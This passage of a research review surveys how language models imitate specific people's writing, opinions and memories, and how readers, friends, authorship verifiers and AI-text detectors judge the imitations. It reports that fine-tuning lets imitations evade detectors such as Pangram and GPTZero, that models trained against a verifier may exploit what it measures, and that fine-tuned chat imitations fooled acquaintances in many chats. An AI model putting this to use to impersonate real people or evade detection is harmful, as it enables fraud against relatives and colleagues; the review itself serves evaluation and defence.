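Readers then saw one human and one machine imitation without knowing which was which. The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. For the question about style, they also saw the author's real passage. The table shows how often they chose the machine's version.

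| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The paper reports these results mainly as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. It gives the 74% as an odds ratio of 8.16. When 74% of choices go to the machine, its odds are 74/26, or about 2.85, and the human writer's odds are 26/74, or about 0.35, so the ratio between them is roughly 8. The percentages for prompted models come from reversing this conversion.

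The two columns aren't perfectly matched, since the first covers 50 authors and three models and the second 30 authors and one model. But when authors are compared individually, fine-tuning still raised the machine's share of the style judgements for 29 of the 30, by a median of 34 percentage points. A more serious limitation is that each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage. Thousands of judgements therefore rest on 30 machine texts, and a result for a single author may reflect that passage more than the model.

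These readers were choosing the better of two imitations. An 80% share means GPT-4o usually beat a talented creative-writing student, but neither may have come very close to Rushdie. To measure impersonation, the readers would have had to choose between GPT-4o's passage and one Rushdie wrote.

The general readers' judgements of style are also hard to interpret. They agreed little with one another, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.54 for the trained writers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a related paper on the same experiment, analysed the reasons that readers gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organisation, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. Some general readers may simply have chosen the passage that was easier to read.

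Fine-tuning had an even larger effect on how often AI-text detectors flagged the passages. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which is presumably one passage out of 30. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning evidently removed much of the machine style, but neither result shows that the passages sounded like their target authors. Before fine-tuning, the density of clichés explained about 16% of the link between a high detector score and the trained writers' dislike of a passage, and afterwards it explained almost none.

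Prompted imitations rarely pass verifiers such as LUAR and STAR, seemingly in part because of their machine style. A fine-tuned model that loses this style may pass much more often, even if it has learned little else about the person. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't run an authorship verifier on their passages. Doing so would take little effort and be informative, especially if the experiment also scored each passage against the other 29 authors.

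Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81, so money is not much of an obstacle. Authors with more published text were no easier to imitate. These results don't show that a handful of emails would be enough, however, because even the cheapest run used almost 900,000 training tokens. Few private people have written that much in public, though someone with access to years of their messages might have a comparable amount. In chats, unlike in novels, the people an impersonator needs to fool usually know the sender.

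The readers' preferences don't seem to depend on copying, since Chakrabarty and colleagues found little overlap between the generated passages and the real ones. Copying was also a possible explanation because two of the 30 authors were Kazuo Ishiguro and Junot Díaz, and in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* models reproduced memorised passages of their work after fine-tuning.

### Training on a verifier's score

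Fine-tuning on someone's books teaches a model to predict their sentences. A developer can also use reinforcement learning with a verifier's score as the reward. The model writes something, the verifier scores it, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring texts become more likely.

In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (December 2025), Liu, Bahja and colleagues trained models to write stories in the styles of Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy. They first trained a style judge to tell whether two passages of fiction had the same author. They then trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model for each of the four writers, using one novel by each as the reference. The judge's score made up most of the reward, and the rest depended on the story's quality and on whether it was complete and the right length.

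To make the scores readable, the researchers rescaled them:

style score = (s − a) / (b − a), cut off at 0 and 1

Here s is the raw similarity between a generated story and a passage by the author, a is the 25th percentile of similarity between human passages by different authors, and b is the 75th percentile of similarity between human passages by the same author. If a were 0.1 and b were 0.8, a raw similarity of 0.45 would become 0.5.

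| Target author | Trained 8B model | Best untrained model (GPT-oss-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0.984 | 0.521 |
| Mark Twain | 0.962 | 0.663 |
| Thomas Hardy | 0.819 | 0.511 |
| Charles Dickens | 0.807 | 0.370 |

The trained models beat a general model 15 times their size by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues suggest that Dickens and Hardy were harder because their novels mix in French phrases, dialect and archaic words.

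The highest scores look almost too good. The measure is constructed so that three quarters of genuine same-author pairs score below 1. The Austen stories averaged 0.984, so by this measure they probably resembled *Pride and Prejudice* more closely than most writers' books resemble each other. That could happen if the stories were a superb pastiche of a single novel, or if the model had learned which features raise the score and overused them.

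We can't distinguish between these possibilities from the scores, because the same judge filtered the stories used in an earlier stage of training, supplied the reward and produced the final results. The general models in the comparison had never trained against this judge, so the comparison may favour the trained models.

As a precaution, Liu and colleagues chose the judge from four candidates partly because it rarely gave high scores to passages by different authors, errors that a model could exploit. They also kept *Pride and Prejudice* and Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* out of the judge's training data. This shows that the judge wasn't relying on memorised passages from those novels, but it doesn't show that a high score still means a close likeness after a model has been trained to get high scores. They acknowledge that the judge's scores may partly reflect vocabulary and meaning,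 and that the models may repeat structures that earn high rewards, such as similar openings.

A model trained against a verifier learns whatever the verifier measures. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) rewarded models for resembling human examples, using a program that learned to tell the models' output from the human examples. The paper lists as a limitation that the choice of features strongly influences which attributes the model learns to match. A model trained against a verifier that counts function words would presumably match the target author's function words but might not learn how the author opens a letter.

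### Language models in all three roles

Language models can also verify authorship. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (Nguyen, Hu and Le, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 on imitating authors, disguising their writing and verifying authorship. The texts were speeches by American presidents, Quora posts, and essays by ordinary people.

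Gemini imitated authors better than o3-mini, even though o3-mini was the best verifier. On its own, o3-mini verified authorship with an accuracy of 0.89, against 0.39 for Gemini. The researchers then gave o3-mini imitations in place of the author's known texts and asked it to recognise a genuine text. With Gemini's imitations, it was right 87% of the time for speeches, 89% for Quora posts and 71% for essays. With its own imitations, it was right 70%, 73% and 65% of the time.

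These percentages are difficult to interpret without knowing how often o3-mini would also have accepted a stranger's text. The ranking of the imitators also depends on the measure. GPT-4o mini ranked first and Gemini second when judged by word overlap and predictability. Still, how well a model recognises a style seems to be a poor guide to how well it can produce it. This fits GPT-4o's failure, in Zeng and Nini's test, to reproduce the habits it had listed.

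Gemini's imitations worked better when it also had information about the author, such as their name or background. Imitations of speeches scored 87% with this information and 82% without it, and imitations of essays scored 71% and 69%. The likely reason is that the models already knew how presidents talk.

Nguyen and colleagues also had one model imitate the author and another disguise the result, alternating for five rounds. Imitation could partly restore a disguised style, but less so each time. The Quora posts and essays soon drifted towards machine writing, and GPTZero generally classified them as such after the second round. If someone hides their style with a language model, another model may therefore recover some of it. However, the evidence comes entirely from automatic measures, and o3-mini served as both the verifier and the judge of disguise.

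### Verifiers that the model has not seen

Once a model has trained on a verifier's score, a high score from that verifier is no longer good evidence of likeness. The problem is easiest to see in a task with a known right answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model must replace digits according to a rule. Every replacement in the final answer must be right, but the verifier checks only the last pair of digits, so an answer that is right only at the end earns the same reward as a correct one. Because the researchers know the correct answer, they can measure gains in reward and correctness separately.

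There is no objective measure of whether a text matches an author's style, so the closest substitute is a second verifier that was not used in training. Suppose training raises the acceptance rate for the model's imitations from 10% to 90% on the verifier that supplied the reward, but only from 10% to 25% on the second one. If the second verifier accepts 85% of the target author's genuine texts and 5% of other people's, the normalised score after training is (25 − 5)/(85 − 5), or 25%. This score is a much better estimate than the 90% of what the model has learned about the author.

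The second verifier should work differently from the first. For a model trained against LUAR, LambdaG would be a better check than STAR, which may share LUAR's weaknesses. Using a different kind of verifier isn't a complete safeguard, though. The 2023 survey describes texts that researchers designed to mislead several attribution programs at once, and these were also more likely to mislead another program, even one that used different features.

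A developer can easily spoil a second verifier by accident. If they train 20 versions of a model and keep the one that the second verifier scores highest, that verifier has influenced the result. If all 20 versions are equally good and random error in the measured acceptance rate has a standard deviation of three points, the highest-scoring version will appear five to six points better than it is, on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the version first and then running the second verifier once, on target authors not used in the choice.

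Human judges are also necessary, because both verifiers may accept a text that no reader would. The people who judged the literary imitations could have noticed a sentence that repeats itself or a character who changes sex, errors that BigBird would not necessarily have detected. To get both baselines, evaluators should mix the imitations with genuine passages by the target author, preferably unpublished, and passages by other writers in the same genre, then ask the judges which ones the target author wrote.

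## Imitating what a person knows and thinks

Verifiers can't tell whether an imitation knows what the target author knows. With the nouns masked, a message about Anna's tortoise looks the same to LambdaG as one about her crocodile, and even a verifier that picks up topics can't check whether a statement is true. Testing an imitation's knowledge therefore requires other methods, which depend on the kind of knowledge:

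| Kind of knowledge | Example | Can a model get it from public text? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts | Where Anna works | Usually, if she has an online presence | Questions with documented answers |
| Stated opinions | Her letter to a newspaper against a bypass | Yes, if she published them | Interviews or posts that the model has not seen |
| Likely views on new questions | What she would think of a congestion charge | Only by inference | Answers she gives privately, twice |
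| Private memories | The tortoise's name | Rarely | Questions about real and invented events |
| Limits of knowledge | She has never heard of a certain drug | Hardly ever, since people seldom list what they don't know | Questions she couldn't answer |

### Public facts and stated opinions

In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) collected 23,536 interviews with 1,000 public figures. They had GPT-4.1 imitate the 100 people with the most material and answer questions from the most recent fifth of each person's interviews. The model could use the earlier interviews but not the recent ones, though it may have seen some of those in training.

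Given only the person's name, GPT-4.1 chose the right answer to 85.9% of multiple-choice questions about what the person had said. Adding 1,000 of the person's earlier answers raised this to 89.3%. Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters can store far fewer facts but still got 74.4% from the name alone, so some of the right answers were probably plausible guesses.

When GPT-4.1 answered in its own words, three language models judged whether it contradicted known facts about the person. Given only the person's name, it contradicted them in 7% to 20% of answers, depending on the judge. Given 1,000 earlier answers, it did so in 6% to 12%. Contradictions were most common on questions about background and social roles (roughly 16% to 23%) and rarest on motivations and values (under 3.5%). A birthplace is much easier to contradict than a belief in hard work, so this difference doesn't mean that the model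 knew people's values better than their backgrounds.

The models did worse on people with fewer interviews. Contradictions were 27% to 40% more frequent across all 1,000 people than among the best-documented 100. Most private people have given no interviews. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that models have trouble reconstructing details about people who rarely appear in their training data, and may invent those details.

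A model that can search the web can look up a person instead of relying on what it has memorised. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that such models could infer people's demographics from a username with moderate to high accuracy. Staufer cites a 2023 study in which models inferred traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. An impersonator could use these guesses to make a message more plausible, but these guesses mostly describe traits the person shares with many others.

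*InterviewSim* fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen 3 on each person's interviews. This raised the model's multiple-choice score from 74.4% to 79.0%, but also raised the rate of contradictions in its own answers from 14.7% to 16.6%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning teaches a model how someone talks but not what they know. The multiple-choice result doesn't quite fit this conclusion, because the model seems to have learned some facts well enough to recognise them among several options, though not well enough to state them reliably.

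### New questions for Daniel Dennett

Testing a model on a person's published opinions doesn't show whether it can work out what they would say next. One way to test this is to ask the person questions they have never answered in print, keep the answers private and put the same questions to the model.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested how well a language model could imitate Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on Dennett's writing. Dennett then answered ten philosophical questions, and the model answered each one four times. The researchers used all of the model's answers instead of picking the best ones. Participants saw the five answers to each question and tried to identify Dennett's, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

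The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his own answer 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary research participants did little better than chance.

The experts picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time, which understates how well they could recognise it, because it appeared alongside four machine answers. If those four were equally tempting, the experts chose each one 12.25% of the time. At odds of 51 to 12.25, they would pick Dennett's answer over a single machine answer about 81% of the time.

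The result was still striking for such an early model. But Dennett had published far more than most people. The experts could also have used his style as well as his views to pick out his answers, so the test can't show how much of the model's success came from predicting his opinions.

### Scoring against the person's own consistency

Survey questions remove style almost completely, because the person and the model both choose from fixed answers. Researchers can also repeat the questions later to measure how consistent the person is. If someone changes their answer to a question after two weeks, a model's failure to match one of the two answers is weak evidence that it imitates the person poorly.

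Suppose Anna answers 100 questions and then answers them again two weeks later. She gives the same answer to 80 of them. A model that has never seen her answers matches her first set on 68. Researchers usually divide one by the other:

normalised accuracy = 68% / 80% = 85%

The 85% can overstate how well the model captures Anna's own views. If the most common answer in the population matches hers on 60 questions, a program with no information about her would get 60/80, or 75%, by always giving that answer. The formula used earlier for verifiers corrects for this. With the most common answer as the lower baseline and Anna's self-agreement as the upper one, the model's score is (68 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 40%.

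A model can match a person's answers more often than the person does when asked again, although Brunet's conceptual paper on AI copies of people, *Identity from the Outside* (2026), treats the person's own consistency as the ceiling for any copy. Suppose Anna gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, with random lapses. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but a model that always predicts her usual answer is right 90% of the time. Its normalised accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by her self-agreement, is 0.90/0.82, or about 110%. Self-agreement is still a useful yardstick, as long as readers don't take 100% to mean a perfect copy.

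### A thousand interviewed people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study to use this measure. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, and repeated it two weeks later. A language model then predicted each person's survey answers from their interview. In the first version of the study, its normalised accuracy was 85%.

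The researchers have since revised the paper heavily and rerun the predictions with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the new results on 150 survey questions. The last two columns apply the calculations from Anna's example to the reported averages.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Divided by self-agreement | Above the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer in the sample) | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
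| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same, with a fine-tuned open model | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Demographics look fairly useful in the third column but almost worthless in the fourth. The interviews helped a great deal, but not mainly because participants had already answered the survey questions in them. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantively with the interview. They estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a workplace supervisor.

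The fine-tuned model, Qwen 3.5, was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions whose answers it had to predict, an advantage that an impersonator would rarely have.

In a further test in the paper, removing a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so about 24 minutes of someone's answers may be nearly as useful as two hours. In another, a model condensed the interviews into bullet points, which removed the person's wording. Accuracy was still 68.7%, so a model evidently doesn't need samples of someone's style to predict their opinions.

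Conversely, knowing about someone seems to do little to help a model reproduce their writing. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models*, had seven models continue recent novels by five well-known authors. Descriptions of the author's background and personality helped little and sometimes made the result worse. Descriptions of the author's language and habitual metaphors worked best. The models also imitated linguistic style better than story structure.

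### Predicting a person or their demographic group

A model may predict that a 70-year-old churchgoer from Alabama opposes a policy because most such people do. This prediction can be accurate even though it uses nothing specific to that person. If the person disagreed with most of the group, the model would get their view wrong, and their family would notice.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins, which are language models that each have one person's survey answers in the prompt. The tests covered 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. The participants came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*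 (2026), the original Twin-2K-500 twins were 71.7% accurate, which is about 88% of the rate at which participants matched their own earlier answers when asked again.

For the new studies, Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether people who score higher on a question have twins who also score higher.

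| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built with hundreds of personal answers were barely more accurate than those built from demographics alone. The answers did improve the correlation, so the twins contained some individual information, but the correlation was still low, at 0.197.

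Peng and colleagues also criticised the 2024 interview study because its data weren't public, so outsiders couldn't tell how closely the interviews matched the test questions. The study's revised version partly addresses this criticism. When Claude had only demographics, its predictions agreed more with predictions for a generic person (75%) than with the real participant (61%). When it had interviews and surveys, its predictions agreed more with the participant (73%) than with the generic predictions (64%).

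The two studies are easier to reconcile if personal information mainly helps with questions close to what the person has already discussed. The General Social Survey covers attitudes, as did much of the material in the prompts, while many of Peng's outcomes involved unfamiliar situations. Park and colleagues found a similar limit in five economic games with real money. The average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with interviews and surveys, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everybody.

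Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, tested the effect of topic directly. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance and zoning, then asked models to infer each person's beliefs about these topics. In a separate task, the models predicted how new information, such as a two-day limit on keeping surveillance footage, would change the person's mind.

GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on whose interview it read and on which topic:

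| What GPT-4o received | Current beliefs | Response to new information |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| The person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| The person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

An interview about surveillance was therefore almost useless for inferring the same person's current beliefs about zoning. Someone else's interview on the right topic didn't help with the second task either, at 39.3%. The model needed an interview with the right person on the right topic, which suggests it matched new questions to related statements without learning how the person thinks in general.

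Newer models had the same difficulty predicting changes of mind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.0% on current beliefs and 68.6% on responses to new information, even though the second measure counted a prediction as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale. The models often failed to predict that an opinion would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether opinions would change only 49% of the time, but when it detected a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. The human figures come from only 13 people, so they are rather uncertain.

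Personality scores add less than interviews seem to. Stojanov (2026, *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*) created GPT-4o personas for 177 people and compared the personas' answers with the people's own on 91 psychological measures. Some personas had only the person's demographics, and others also had their scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. Adding the scores made the personas' answers vary much more, closer to the variation among humans, but made the personas only slightly more similar to the people they represented. A group of personas can therefore have a realistic spread of opinions even when many of them don't match the opinions of the people they represent.

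Demographics are also more useful for some topics than others. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) found that they added little on sports and entertainment, where a person's earlier opinions were more useful. Evaluators should therefore report results by topic and compare each imitation with the answers of real people who share the target author's age, sex and politics. If the model's answers match those people's as well as they match the author's, it has imitated the group rather than the author.

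### Private memories

Nobody can infer the name of Anna's tortoise from her age and politics. A model can get the name only from Anna, from someone who knows her, or from a text that mentions it. Otherwise it has to avoid the subject or make up a name.

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) examines a gift book in which a model made things up at length about a real woman's life. The book contained 366 daily first-person entries, almost 199,000 words. The only documented inputs for each entry were a template and a quotation for the day, so the model had no source for specific scenes from her past. The woman checked the supposed memories against an independent record before publication. She was both auditor and subject, which could bias the results, but this is hard to avoid because often only the person knows whether a private scene happened.

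Access to someone's files may not be enough for a model to imitate what they know and think. *CloneMem* (2026) gave AI copies long records of a person's life and found that the copies often fell back on generic stories and confused things the person had explored with things they had committed to. For example, if Anna once looked at flats in Leeds, her copy might say that she moved there. The records were synthetic, however, and real ones would be messier.

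A trap question asks about an event that never happened. *OP-Bench* (2026) uses trap questions to test whether AI assistants go along with false claims about earlier conversations. Its instructions call for open-ended questions with phrases like "Do you remember" and for invented memories that are believable but differ from the real ones. The same method suits tests of impersonation. Anna's brother could ask, "Do you remember when the tortoise got stuck under the shed?" Claude similarly suggested asking the false Epstein about Dutch chess twins.

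An imitation that denies remembering anything would never accept an invented event, so the test also needs real ones. Suppose the brother asks about 20 real events and 20 invented ones, and the imitation claims to remember 18 of the real events (90%) and 17 of the invented ones (85%). The difference of five percentage points shows that it mostly just agrees. The real Anna might remember 19 real events and accept two invented ones, a difference of 85 points. Her own mistakes are worth measuring because people misremember too.

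Agreeing that an event happened is also easier than describing it, so the brother should follow up by asking who got the tortoise out, and score the details separately.

### What the person would not know

A model can also expose its impersonation by including details the person wouldn't know. If it is impersonating Anna, a history teacher, and her brother asks about a kidney drug, a precise account of the drug's side effects should make him suspicious.

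*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) had models play 40 real and fictional characters and answer questions about things the characters could not know, such as modern inventions for a historical figure. One set of questions asked directly whether the character knew of the thing. Another asked for a fact about it, with four possible answers and the option of declining.

| Model | Said the character didn't know of it | Declined to give a fact about it |
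|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94% | 64% |

The models usually identified the limit of a character's knowledge when a question pointed to it, but often ignored it when they had a chance to answer. In 519 cases, GPT-5.5 denied that the character knew of a person or fictional figure and then gave a correct fact about them. In 510 of these, it also answered a related question correctly when it played that figure instead, so it wasn't just guessing.

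The multiple-choice format may have encouraged the models to answer, and the characters were mostly easier to define than a living person. A medieval king has clearly never used a telephone, but Anna may or may not have heard of a particular drug. Evaluators can ask her in advance, preferably mixing in subjects she does know so that a model can't pass by declining every question. *Staying In Character* (2026) includes both kinds of question for characters from eight novels, with 2,442 that the character could answer at that point in the story and 1,944 that they could not.

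### Whether knowledge scores say anything about deception

Brunet points out that matching someone's survey answers is a narrow kind of likeness. It doesn't show that a copy could talk with a judge who knows the person and go undetected. Anna's brother is unlikely to ask her to rate her confidence in Congress on a three-point scale, and a scammer who wants money has no reason to mention it.

Opinions may still matter to people who know the target author well. Brunet cites five experiments in which people considered moral traits more essential to someone's identity than memories. When caregivers judged whether a patient with a neurodegenerative disease was still the same person, moral changes affected their judgment more than memory loss did. A message expressing values the target author doesn't hold could therefore alarm a relative. But these studies measured whether people thought someone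 had changed, and the caregivers had no reason to suspect that someone else was speaking.

One reply to Brunet's point is that an impostor may need only one correct personal detail, rather than broad agreement on 150 questions, which would make low knowledge scores less reassuring. The personal details in the messages from Jenny Nicholl's phone could have worked this way, but that is a single case in which the sender knew the victim, so it can't show how much a detail typically helps.

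A model can make fewer factual mistakes when it chooses the subject of a message. Suppose a model impersonating Anna is right about 70% of the facts of her life, but 95% of the time on the few facts it is most confident about. If each message mentions just one of those few, about one message in 20 will contain a mistake. If her brother instead asks five questions about her life, and the model's errors are independent, it will get all five right only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Evaluators should report accuracy separately for facts that the model volunteers and facts that someone else asks about.

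How strongly a correct detail suggests that Anna wrote the message also depends on who else could know it. A fact from her public profile is weak evidence because an impostor could mention it as easily as she could. The tortoise's name is strong evidence if only the family knows it. But if Anna once posted the name under a holiday photo and her brother has forgotten the post, he will mistake it for a private fact and trust the message too much.

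## Whether human readers are deceived

An imitation that gets the tortoise's name right might convince Anna's brother, or he might notice something that no verifier or quiz measures. To find out, researchers have to show imitations to people. Their experiments differ mainly in how well the readers know the target author.

Readers who don't know a person can judge only whether a text seems plausible or resembles whatever samples they have. In a very small experiment in *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), 15 postgraduate students read a Twitter conversation and two possible replies, one real and one by a language model, and said which sounded more like the person in the conversation. Seven chose the real reply, five chose the model's, and three said both. When the model had seen only a paraphrase of the conversation, without its slang, 14 chose the real reply and nobody chose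 the model's. The students could compare the slang in the replies with the slang in the conversation, but they couldn't know what this person would actually have said.

Readers who know a public figure by reputation can check whether a statement fits the person's party and best-known opinions. These readers are the audience for fake quotations from politicians, though few have ever exchanged messages with a politician.

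In an acquaintance test, people who know the target author judge whether a text or chat is really from that person, without being told who wrote it. Friends know how the person jokes, what annoys them and where they went last summer. This test most closely resembles a fraud against a relative or colleague.

Readers of every kind reject some genuine messages, so, as with verifiers, the acceptance rate for genuine messages is the ceiling for imitations. That rate has to be measured in the same experiment, because people who are looking for fakes become suspicious of real messages too.

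### Answers by British public figures

In the first large experiment, readers knew the targets by reputation. For *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* as if it were one of 112 panellists. The model received the question and the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, but no samples of how the panellist talks.

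In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated these answers and transcripts of the real ones on a five-point scale for authenticity, meaning how likely the panellist was to have given the answer. Until the end of the survey, the participants believed that every answer came from the programme.

| Comparison | Average advantage of the first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Imitation over real answer, shown separately | 0.66 |
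| Imitation over real answer, shown side by side | 0.22 |
| Imitation over real answer, shown with the panellist's biography | 0.28 |
| Real answer over a real answer with the wrong panellist's name | 0.46 |
| Imitation over a real answer with the wrong panellist's name | 0.71 |

People rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. A wrong name lowered the rating, so they weren't accepting everything. With the wrong-name answers as the lower baseline, the imitations' normalised score is roughly 0.71/0.46, or 154%. As with a verifier, a score above 100% suggests that the ratings reflect something besides likeness.

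The quality of the answers is the obvious possible explanation. The panellists were speaking live on television, while GPT-4 Turbo wrote tidy answers of about 200 words, which people also rated as much more coherent and relevant. The model had another advantage when readers saw the biography, because it had used the same biography to write its answer. Herbold and colleagues didn't test the model's answers with the wrong panellists' names attached. If those had also received high ratings, we would know that people were rewarding good answers more than good imitations.

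The version published in July 2026, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, adds a check of what the imitations claimed. Readers had judged that the two answers differed in content in 255 of the 520 pairs. The researchers examined 50 of these pairs and found that the model took a different position from the panellist in 13. They estimate that this happened in about 13% of all answers. Authenticity ratings were only weakly related to whether the imitation agreed with the panellist's real answer, so readers could easily accept an opinion that the person had not expressed.

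Readers who said they were familiar with the panellist gave similar ratings, but there were too few of them for a reliable comparison. They probably knew the panellist mostly from television.

### Strangers and friends judging one person

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared strangers with friends directly. A volunteer contributed some 73,000 private messages from about ten years and answered 60 prompts. Half were everyday questions, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently, and half asked about opinions and preferences.

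Five systems based on Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, answered the same prompts. One used a copy of the model fine-tuned on the volunteer's messages. Two used the unmodified model and looked up relevant old messages, one of them through a memory system that organises the messages. The other two each combined fine-tuning with one of these lookup methods. Readers then ranked the volunteer's answer and the five imitations by how plausibly each came from the volunteer.

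Seven of the readers had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and they put the real answer first more often than any imitation. The other five were strangers who had only a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics. They significantly preferred the answers from the unmodified model with a memory system to the volunteer's own.

The friends found that system much less convincing. They ranked the two unmodified models lowest and the two that combined fine-tuning with lookup highest. A developer who tested these systems only on strangers could therefore pick one that friends find among the least convincing.

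One prompt asked whether the volunteer preferred big cities or slower, small ones. The volunteer chose big cities, where "you get to meet all kinds of people". The best-ranked imitation also took a side, complaining that small cities were too slow. The imitation that strangers liked most ranked last. It leaned towards big cities but expressed an occasional wish to slow down in a small town. A stranger may find this balanced answer sensible, but a friend may know that the volunteer doesn't talk like that.

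These results are weak evidence. Guo and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.00000005 for the strangers' preference, but their calculation treats every ranking as independent, although the same five people made them all. If we counted each stranger once and all five had preferred the model, the one-sided p-value would be 1/32, or about 0.03. For the seven friends, the smallest possible value on this basis is 1/128, or about 0.008. And since everyone judged imitations of a single volunteer, the experiment can't show how well friends recognise people in general.

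### Three-minute chats

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest acquaintance test. The researchers built imitations of 12 people and recruited 114 participants who knew at least one of them. Participants held about 1,000 three-minute chats, each with either the real person or a model, and after each chat rated their partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human).

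Half of the 120 conversation topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, needed little personal knowledge, while the rest, such as a favourite holiday, required it. The researchers varied the order of the models and matched each model's reply speed to the typing speed of the person it was imitating.

The prompted models received an excerpt of 15 to 38 messages from one of the person's chats. For the fine-tuned imitations, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to predict the person's next reply from the conversation so far. Most of the models also had a memory system that summarised old conversations, grouped related memories and described general patterns. During a chat, the system started from these descriptions and looked up the details that seemed relevant.

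| Who was chatting | Chats | Judged to be the real person | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 93 | 5.41% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 90 | 12.50% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 96 | 25.00% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama, 500 training examples, with memory | 94 | 25.43% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, 4,000 training examples, with memory | 111 | 35.14% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
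| Llama, full training data, no memory | 93 | 42.11% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama, full training data, simpler memory | 48 | 40.81% | 2.97 | 3.94 |
| Llama, full training data, with memory | 108 | 44.44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 285 | 70.53% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

Participants accepted the real person as genuine in 70.53% of chats, which is the ceiling for the imitations. They accepted the best imitation in 44.44% of chats, or 63% of the ceiling, while Claude reached 35% of the ceiling. There is no lower baseline, because nobody tested a model imitating the wrong person or another human pretending to be the target.

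A friend's verdict of "This is really her" was therefore weak evidence for ruling out the best imitation. Friends were only 1.6 times as likely to give that verdict when talking to the real person as when talking to the fine-tuned Llama, compared with 13 times as likely for GPT-4o. Most verifiers also rejected GPT-4o's prompted imitations, which is consistent with its low pass rate among friends.

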